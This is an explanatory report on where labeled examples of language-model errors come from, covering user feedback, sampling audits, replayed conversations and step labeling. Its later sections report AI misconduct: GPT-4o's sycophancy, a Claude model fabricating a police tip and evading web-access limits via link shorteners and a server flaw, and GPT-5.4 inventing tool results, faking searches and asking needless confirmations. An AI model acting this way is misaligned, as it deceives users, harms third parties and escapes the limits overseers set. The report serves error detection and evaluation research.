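# Where Labeled Examples of Model Errors Come From and What Each Source Misses

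## What a labeled error is and how its source shapes it

A labeled error is a language model's output, or an imitation of such output, together with a judgment that it is wrong and often a note of where and why. The output can be any text the model returns, such as an answer, a summary, a program, or a page of reasoning. It is wrong if it fails to meet some standard, such as the facts, a document the model had to summarize, or the rules of arithmetic. Developers use labeled errors to train a model to avoid mistakes, to train other systems to catch them, and to test whether the training worked.

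The source of a labeled error is the process that supplies it. Users complain about bad answers, auditors read samples of ordinary output, and red teams look for inputs that make a model fail. Programs edit correct answers by fixed rules, models write wrong answers on request, and paid experts find errors, judge them or plant them. A developer who relies on only one source gets many errors of some kinds and very few of others, in proportions that seldom match those of the errors the model makes.

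### Answers, passages and steps

Take a small sum. A shop has three boxes of twelve pencils and five loose ones. How many pencils is that? The right answer is 41. Suppose a model writes:

1. 3 × 12 = 38.
2. So the boxes hold 38 pencils.
3. 38 + 5 = 43.

A label can cover the whole answer ("wrong"), a passage (the characters "38" in the first line) or a step (step 1). Finer labels give a developer more information, but they leave more room for disagreement, since one annotator may mark "38" and another the whole equation. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) studies test sets for hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up or that contradict its source. It compared 6,280 pairs of differing markings that people had made on the same answers. In 22.3% of the pairs, the two people had marked the same number of passages, with one person's markings inside the other's.

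The same three steps can contain one, two or three labeled errors, depending on how the labeling rule treats steps that follow a mistake, such as step 3, which adds correctly to a wrong number. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked experts to mark only the earliest wrong step, since the status of everything after it is debatable, so they would label only step 1. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, also count any step that derives from a mistake as wrong, so they would label all three. Under the rules of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound, steps 1 and 3 would be labeled wrong. Step 2 passes because it only restates the position, while step 3 fails because it uses the false number to reach a conclusion.

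A model's measured error rate also depends on whether annotators grade steps or whole solutions. Annotators for Pandit and colleagues graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad problems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions. A solution can also reach the right answer through a wrong step, which a check of the final answer alone would miss. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in 3.5% on grade-school problems and in 51.8% on their hardest set.

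### What developers do with negatives

A labeled error becomes a negative when a developer uses it as an example of what a model should not produce. Papers on error detection often call the same item a positive, because it is what a detector is meant to find.

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every text in the training set, so developers usually filter out wrong answers, as Cheng, Lu and colleagues note in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026). Their method keeps wrong answers by giving every response a score of 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is wrong but the checking program can read it, and 0 if the program can't read it.

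A common alternative is the preference pair: one prompt with two responses, of which one is "chosen" and the other, the negative, is "rejected". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs to favor the chosen response over the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out where this training leads if it succeeds completely:

new(y) ∝ ref(y) × [chosen(y) / rejected(y)]^(1/β)

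Here ref(y) is the probability of text y under the model before training, chosen(y) and rejected(y) are its probabilities among the chosen and rejected responses, and β sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. Text that is more common among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones becomes less likely. But ref(y) multiplies everything, so if the model almost never wrote y before training, there is almost no probability to remove. This is one reason to prefer on-policy errors, meaning errors made by the same model that is being trained or checked. The formula describes the ideal solution, though, and in a real network, training on one text also shifts the probability of similar texts.

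Pan and colleagues found that performance changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected responses and held the chosen ones fixed, while better chosen responses helped consistently. The rejected response still has to differ from the chosen one, or the model learns nothing from the pair. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had a model write 64 responses to each prompt and scored them automatically. They used the best response as the chosen one and the response nearest to two standard deviations below the average score, which need not be the worst, as the rejected one. The gains shrank when the responses came from other models. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), warns that some failures arise only when a model continues from its own earlier text, and that preference training on a curated set of pairs may do little to fix them.

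Developers also use negatives to train detectors and reward models. A detector is any system trained or prompted to recognize errors, whether it classifies whole answers, writes critiques or grades each step. A reward model scores outputs, and those scores are used to train another model, which can then be rewarded for errors the reward model misses. Training either one also requires correct outputs, which should differ from the negatives in little besides the error. Otherwise the system can learn to detect an incidental feature of how the negatives were produced.

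*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect may be. It scores detectors by F1, an average of recall (the share of real errors that a detector flags) and precision (the share of flags that are real errors) that reaches 1 only when both are perfect. A detector fine-tuned on deliberately written wrong answers scored 0.996 on more answers of the same kind. The same fine-tuning method scored 0.671 and 0.663 on two collections of errors that models had made unprompted. The collections differ in other ways, notably in the length of the reference text, but length does not explain most of the gap, because the score was still only 0.725 on the shortest texts in the second collection.

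Test data has to meet a higher standard than training data. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector lost only 0.02 to 0.03 in F1 when 15% of its training labels were wrong. Wrong labels in the test set can distort the measurement far more, especially when the labeler and the detector work alike and so make the same mistakes. In one comparison, a language model labeled the test set using a fixed prompt, and the detector was a language model using the same prompt with three examples added. The detector scored 0.929 against those labels but 0.692 against human labels on the same outputs. Test data should also reflect the base rate, the share of outputs that contain an error in the setting where the detector will run, because precision depends on it.

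### How the text arose and who judged it

How the wrong text in a labeled error came to exist is easily confused with who judged it wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a group of datasets, contains several combinations of text origin and labeler, four of which appear below.

| Material | How the wrong text arose | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| University-level science and mathematics | GPT-4 planted an error in an expert's solution | The researchers, by hand |
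| Medical exam questions | GPT-4 answered questions selected so that it got 80% wrong | An answer key and two clinicians |
| Law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to two-way questions | Lawyers, doctors and Lojban specialists, sentence by sentence |
| Programming | GPT-4 planted a bug in a working program | Test cases, then two programmers |

A found error is one that a model made in ordinary use or on ordinary tasks. A provoked error is one that a model made because someone set out to make it fail. A constructed error is one that a rule, a person or a model put into a text on purpose. A user, an expert, a program or another model can label any of the three.

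Belikova and Rykov use nearly the same categories, which they call natural, semi-natural and synthetic, and they also keep an error's origin separate from its labeling. Their natural class holds outputs that someone collected first and checked afterwards. It is closest to real use, but its builders cannot control which errors appear. In the semi-natural class, the model makes the error itself under conditions that someone has arranged. For example, one test set withholds the document needed to answer the question, and another selects real user queries likely to cause trouble. Such a set overstates whatever failure its conditions induce. The synthetic class allows exact control over the kinds and numbers of errors, but the construction introduces artifacts. This class also includes test sets whose builders altered only the reference document. If a model then answers wrongly, the error counts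 as provoked under the definitions above, because the model still made it.

Planting an error does not guarantee that its label is correct. A model asked to write a wrong answer sometimes writes a right one, and the supposedly correct answer next to it may contain a mistake that nobody planted, as Chen and colleagues point out. When Recchia and colleagues reviewed the errors GPT-4 had planted in 187 expert solutions, they kept 95. They rejected some of the rest because GPT-4 had introduced no reasonable error, and others because the original material had faults. In four of the 95, the corrupted working still reached the right answer.

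### The selection identity

Statisticians have a standard account of records that are more likely to include some events than others. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, gives the example of skulls from ancient graves. Small skulls survived burial intact more often than large ones, so the average capacity of the intact skulls underestimates the population's average. His general formula calculates each event's share of the records by multiplying its true frequency by the chance of recording it, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

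For found errors, let p(e) be the share of kind e among all the errors a model makes. Let s(e) be the selection rate, the chance that a source catches and labels an error of that kind once it has occurred. Then

share of e in the collection = p(e) × s(e) / Σ p(k) × s(k)

where the sum runs over all kinds k. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, and that the only source is reports from users.

| Kind of error | Errors made | Selection rate | Expected reports | Share of errors | Share of reports |
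|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 600 | 10% | 60 | 60% | 97.6% |
| Subtle | 300 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 30% | 2.4% |
| Invisible to users | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

A developer who took the reports at face value would conclude that the model hardly ever makes subtle errors.

The table also gives the source's coverage, which is the share of the model's kinds of error that the source can supply at all, weighted by frequency or by harm. Coverage is 90% by frequency, because the source supplies some obvious and some subtle errors but no invisible ones. If an invisible error does ten times the harm of any other, coverage by harm is 900 out of 1,900, or 47%.

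For provoked errors, p(e) is the frequency of the error under the attack or arranged conditions, which may be very different from its frequency in ordinary use. For constructed errors, p(e) depends on the builder's choices instead of how often the model makes the error. In the 20,000 training examples in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, the builders cut back the errors that their templates produced too often and kept rarer structural ones, such as circular references, for variety. The resulting shares reflect the templates and the builders' aims, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often a model argues in a circle.

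In principle, one can reverse the identity and divide the 60 obvious reports by 10% to recover the original 600 errors. Geneticists call this inverse probability weighting, and the limits they have found also apply here. According to a review, *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), every member of the population must have a non-zero chance of inclusion. The 100 invisible errors have no such chance, so no weight can restore them. Very low rates are nearly as much of a problem, because each subtle report stands for 200 errors, so one report gives an estimate of 200 and two give 400. The review adds that when unmeasured factors drive selection, weighting changes the numbers and may create a false sense that the bias has gone.

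The rates are seldom known. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) treats the case where users rate only a few answers, and the chance of a rating depends on how good the answer was. Many combinations of true quality and response rate fit the same rating counts equally well, so an analyst needs outside knowledge of the response rates to choose among them.

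### Three ways to miss an error

A selection rate is the product of three chances: that the error reaches the source, that someone then notices it, and that the label is right. The rate can be low because any one of these is low.

Filters often keep errors from reaching annotators. To save annotators' time, Chen and colleagues picked questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. They concede that this may under-represent subtle errors, which keep most of the right wording. Catching the errors a filter excludes requires choosing questions differently, since additional annotators would not see them either.

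Catching errors that go unnoticed requires a better grader. In the olympiad solutions from Pandit and colleagues, people judged 42% of the steps wrong, but the weaker automatic graders marked nearly every step correct.

Wrong labels remove real errors from a collection and also add false ones. Suppose the 1,000 errors in the table occurred among 10,000 answers, a base rate of 10%, and that users also complain about 1% of the 9,000 correct answers. Those 90 mistaken complaints outnumber the 61 or 62 real ones. As error detectors, the users have a precision of about 41% and a recall of about 6%. Trained annotators also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

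Requiring experts to agree improves the labels, but it also affects which examples are kept. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to up to five experts and discarded it unless three agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The experts had more trouble agreeing on harder problems, so the discarded solutions probably included many of the errors that are hardest to judge.

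## Reports and complaints from users

Users read a model's answers because they need them, and some complain when an answer fails. These complaints are a source of found errors and can reach the developer through several channels.

The simplest report is a thumbs-down, which records only that something was wrong. In a written complaint, the user can also explain what was wrong. Many users instead correct the model in their next message by rephrasing the request, pointing out the mistake, giving the right answer or asking for what was missing. Others never mention a problem, but their tone worsens as the conversation goes on. People outside the conversation may also report an incident, for example when a model has done something on their website.

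Complaints are more useful when users explain more. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had one model plant errors in good answers and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to improve the results. Qwen3-8B removed the planted error 49% of the time with no hint, about 60% when told only that something was wrong (which is all a thumbs-down conveys), 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

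Users often correct a model in their next message, but these corrections are hard to collect. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. Feedback appeared in 30 of the users' 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn on. Praise was rare, and the negative feedback included requests for more detail. Because reading every message by hand is slow, they also tried using GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback. With their best prompt, it caught 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct.

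Even a genuine complaint may not describe an error. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan is adding a preference missing from the first message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to identify which complaints in real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it selected only 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. A developer who labeled every answer that drew a complaint as an error would train a model to treat many acceptable answers as wrong.

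### Who presses the button

Suppose 80% of a model's answers satisfy users, and that satisfied users rate an answer 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the 800 satisfying ones get 8 thumbs-up and the other 200 get 20 thumbs-down, so measured approval is 8 out of 28, or about 29%.

The same 28 ratings could have come from much worse models:

| Answers that satisfy | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
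|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10% | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% | 8 | 20 |
| 28.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8 | 20 |

Morandi and Viswanathan set out the problem as a pair of equations. Take n answers on one topic, of which a share q satisfy. Let r₊ be the chance that a satisfied user rates an answer and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Then

expected ratings = n × [q × r₊ + (1 − q) × r₋]

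expected thumbs-up = n × q × r₊

The developer knows n and can count the ratings and the thumbs-up, which gives two equations in three unknowns, q, r₊ and r₋. More data reduces the random error in the counts but does not add a third equation.

To see how much this matters, they simulated feedback on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored every answer. They counted answers that scored at least 7 out of 10 as satisfying. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and dropped about half of the data because it fit none of them. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate. They then hid the scores of all unrated answers and tested how well several methods could recover the true share of satisfying answers, which was 62.5%.

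| Method | What it assumes about who rates | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw approval | Everyone is equally likely to rate | 26% |
| Inverse probability weighting | Rates differ only between topics | 38% |
| Bayesian model, basic | Rates differ only between topics | 36% |
| Bayesian model, global rates | Dissatisfied users rate at a different rate, the same in every topic | 85% |
| Bayesian model, weak priors | Both rates vary by topic, and little is known about them | 30% |
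| Bayesian model, informed priors | Both rates vary by topic, and their rough size is known | 55% |

Weighting fails here because it uses each topic's overall rating rate, so it can correct for topics in which people rate often, but not for angry users who rate more often than contented ones within a topic. A prior is a range of values that an analyst considers plausible before looking at the data. The informed priors put r₊ at around 7% and r₋ at around 2.5 times that, and they include no specific guess about quality. Every Bayesian variant without informed priors was off by 22 to 33 points.

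The test somewhat favors the successful method, because Morandi and Viswanathan calibrated the 7% on the same simulator, where satisfied users leave ratings 7% of the time on average. In 50 repeated simulations, the method's 95% interval always contained the true value, but the typical interval was 40 points wide. When satisfied and dissatisfied users rated equally often, the informed priors were wrong and the method's estimate was off by 12.5 points, while simple weighting was almost exact.

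Their recipe for finding the response rates in a new product is also circular. The analyst assumes that about half of all answers satisfy users, doubles the observed rate of thumbs-up to get r₊, and takes the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up as the ratio of r₋ to r₊. With the 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down above, this gives an r₊ of 1.6% and a ratio of 2.5, as in the second row of the table. Putting those values back into the equations gives a satisfaction rate of 50%, whatever the true rate is. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their priors are wide enough to allow for a poor guess. But if the first row is true, the real ratio is 10, and a prior as wide as theirs, centered on 2.5, gives only about a 1% chance of a ratio that high.

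A small set of conversations that people have judged for quality would provide firmer knowledge and is recommended as a check. Building it requires someone to review answers that no user rated.

A successful correction would still fix only the estimate. The developer might learn that 180 failures went unreported, but would not have those failures as examples. The correction also assumes that users judge correctly, since every simulated thumbs-up went to a satisfying answer.

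### Training on what users report

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints lead to better training data. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to requests whose first answers had drawn negative feedback. In one condition they gave it only the request, and in another they also gave it the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per condition. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer, harder requests from real users in WildBench. The scores with conversations from WildChat were as follows.

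| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answers revised to meet them | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Models trained on answers revised to meet the complaints scored best on the short questions but worst of the trained models on the hard ones. Focusing on requests that had drawn complaints did not help on WildBench either, since random requests worked at least as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely.

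They also tried KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad label on each answer, not matched pairs. It pushed the models toward answers users had praised and away from those they had criticized, again with mixed results. The praise was part of the problem, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) and thanked the model when it complied. A developer who treats praised answers as good examples would include these answers.

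Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that complaints are useful but the graders' judgments don't reflect this. They took 1,000 real complaints that applied to all users and had two models revise the original answers, with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while Qwen3-8B resolved it in 53% and 26%. Yet when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions directly, it tended to pick those made without the complaint.

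When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the time for Qwen3-8B. An analysis of planted errors suggests that the judge favored style, since revisions made without a complaint contained more stylistic changes and fewer substantive ones. Judges also did worse on errors that a model of similar strength had been unable to fix without help. If this pattern is general, users report some errors that a developer would miss by relying on a model to label them.

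The evidence is stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. An automatic check tested whether each revision had resolved the issue. Human annotators agreed with it closely on planted errors (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on real conversations (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train a model. Biased grading could explain part of the drop on WildBench, but nobody has rerun that experiment with a grader known to recognize the fixes.

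Meta has tried user signals on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained small models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, send a "love" reaction, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards, for reasons that apply to any collection of ratings.

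The timing of users' ratings biased the predictor trained on them. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question before it, so the predictor favored long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could score an answer by the activity and ignore its quality. It also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed before the answer arrived.

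A reward model trained on user traffic gave Version 12 a win rate of 70.7%, but engagement fell in the live test. The team afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. It used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only as extra scores when choosing which sampled answers to train on. Since Meta was optimizing for engagement, even a perfect predictor would have given little information about whether an answer was true.

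### When users approve of the error

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Early users liked it, but the company withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

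The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable responses, so the new reward probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

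The checks before release failed for related reasons. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it, but the test relied partly on thumbs ratings, the kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, so it was not an independent check. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable test results, and it decided to release the model.

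The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

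Low response rates cannot explain this failure. If everyone had rated every answer, the flattering ones might have scored even higher. They would appear in the ratings as satisfying answers, so a developer building preference pairs from those ratings would label them as the preferred answers, and training would strengthen the error. User feedback did help OpenAI recognize the problem, but only after the model's public release.

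### Following a change in mood

OpenAI has since tried to use what people reveal in conversation without pressing a feedback button. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search through past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. Reasoning models flag conversations in which the user's mood worsens, check whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, quote the evidence and group similar cases. OpenAI uses mood only to guide the search. It does not reward the model for keeping users cheerful, which could bring back the GPT-4o problem.

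Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, and the usefulness of worsening sentiment for finding violations depends on them. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the judges would examine the 10,000 with worsening sentiment and could find 200 violations, while a random 10,000 would contain about 110. Another 900 violations would be in the conversations where sentiment did not worsen.

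Some errors were identified only because of what the user wrote afterwards. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the mistake became clear only when the user reported that all the data was gone. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. An auditor who read only the first answer in each conversation might have missed both errors.

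In other cases the judges found problems that users appeared not to have noticed. One user asked ChatGPT to help rewrite messages begging another person for a gift card. ChatGPT had earlier warned against asking for money but then wrote a polished appeal. The judge identified a possible romance scam. It had examined the conversation only because the pleas for money read like signs of distress in the user, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

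Sheahan supports the method with two checks. The judges' summaries reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which suggests that the judges respond to real features of the models. But those differences had already appeared in release notes and on social media, so the comparison provides little evidence that the method can find unknown errors. In a separate test against human experts' labels, GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o1 at finding problems and rating their severity. Bad behavior was far more common in that test than in ordinary traffic, so GPT-5's precision would be lower in use.

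This search misses errors that leave the user content, and it would have missed much of GPT-4o's flattery. A developer can find such errors only by examining conversations that seemed to go well, or by replaying old conversations through a new model and comparing the answers.

### People outside the conversation

Model errors sometimes harm people other than the user. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT repeatedly gave step-by-step advice to a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The judges noticed the conversation because the user became anxious about getting a reply from her. If the plan had gone smoothly, the user might have clicked thumbs-up. The girl could not give feedback on the conversation and probably did not know that a model was involved.

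When models act on websites on their own, there may be no user to report an error. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was running in an automated test that had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a form for tips.

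The model's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article that quotes the company's report. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Nobody had set out to make the model fail, so this was a found error even though it happened during a test.

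No one was in a position to complain. No user was reading the output. The police could have complained as outsiders, but the notification email went to spam and no investigator received the tip. Even if an officer had read it, it would have looked like a message from a member of the public, and the officer would have had no reason to write to an AI company.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28. That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published its findings two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

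Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other kinds of unintended action. In other cases, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact, and it notified the government agencies involved. It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The spam filter limited the harm in Philadelphia, but it also helped hide the error until someone at Anthropic examined the logs.

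## Checking samples of ordinary output

Developers can find errors without waiting for complaints by checking every item in a random sample of a model's ordinary output, including answers that satisfied users. The errors they find include kinds that users seldom report, such as a plausible but wrong date.

Coverage depends partly on the size of the sample, since 10,000 answers will probably not include an error that occurs once in 100,000. It also depends on the checker. An answer key works for questions with one known answer, but most users ask other kinds of questions. Tests work for programs, though they miss any behavior they don't exercise. A model acting as judge can check almost anything but makes mistakes of its own.

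Even grading against an answer key requires a program to read the model's answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) first used a program that extracted a single letter from each response. It misread responses from wordy models, and one model's measured accuracy was off by 26 percentage points until Chen regraded the answers.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

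Past output contains the current model's errors. To find the next model's errors before release, OpenAI has it continue old conversations, a method described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
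2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior, and take the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

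Researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the conversations for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that the model has not done.

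In the main test, the researchers forecast rates for GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. They improved their setup after GPT-5.4 came out but finalized the forecasts before looking at the results. Four of the 20 categories appear below, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
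| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that invented tool results would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled, to about 21 times the predicted rate.

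To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the product's. They have since fixed it. If the simulation had matched the product's conditions perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts.

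Calculator hacking was also the method's main success at finding something new. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, but the audit was run afterwards. This single example of a fairly common behavior is weak evidence of how likely the audit is to find rarer ones.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three changes of model, giving 27 cases. The real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases the prompts missed concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts, so they indicated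 no direction. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer in 8, although a developer learns which categories those are only after release.

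Replayed conversations are also harder for models to identify as tests than purpose-built tests, which models often recognize and may treat differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 99% of conventional tests.

The sample excluded employees, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface (API), the coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. It would therefore contain no examples of a model misreading attached contracts, however often that happened. In a separate test on about 120,000 employee sessions with Codex, a second model imitated the tools so that the new model could not damage live systems. When the second model had access to the original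 session, the code and past tool results, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

Developers without their own traffic can replay public conversations. When researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

A forecast can match the later result even when both are wrong. Step 5 reuses the grading prompts from step 4, so an error the grader can't detect is missing from both rates. The categories also leave out most plain mistakes. If a model gives a wrong date and nothing in its reasoning marks the date as doubtful, the answer fits none of the 20 categories. Finding that error requires an answer key or a judge that can identify the correct date.

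### Labeling steps by finishing the solution

An answer key can also supply labels for the steps of a solution. The usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of these continuations reach the right answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team used eight continuations per step. They labeled a step wrong only if all eight failed. Suppose a model continues the pencil sum from earlier (3 × 12 + 5 = 41) and a much harder problem, with these results:

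| Step | Continuations that reach the right answer | Automatic label | True status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 8 of 8 | Right | Right |
| 3 × 12 = 38 | 2 of 8 | Right | Wrong |
| A valid step in an olympiad problem | 0 of 8 | Wrong | Right |

The wrong step in the second row passes because two continuations multiplied again and got 36. This will happen often. If each continuation has a 20% chance of recovering from the slip, at least one of eight will recover with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. In the third row the step is valid, but the model can't solve the rest of the problem. Even a model that succeeds 10% of the time from that point will fail in all eight continuations with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The count measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a step, which depends on the model's ability as well as on whether the step is correct.

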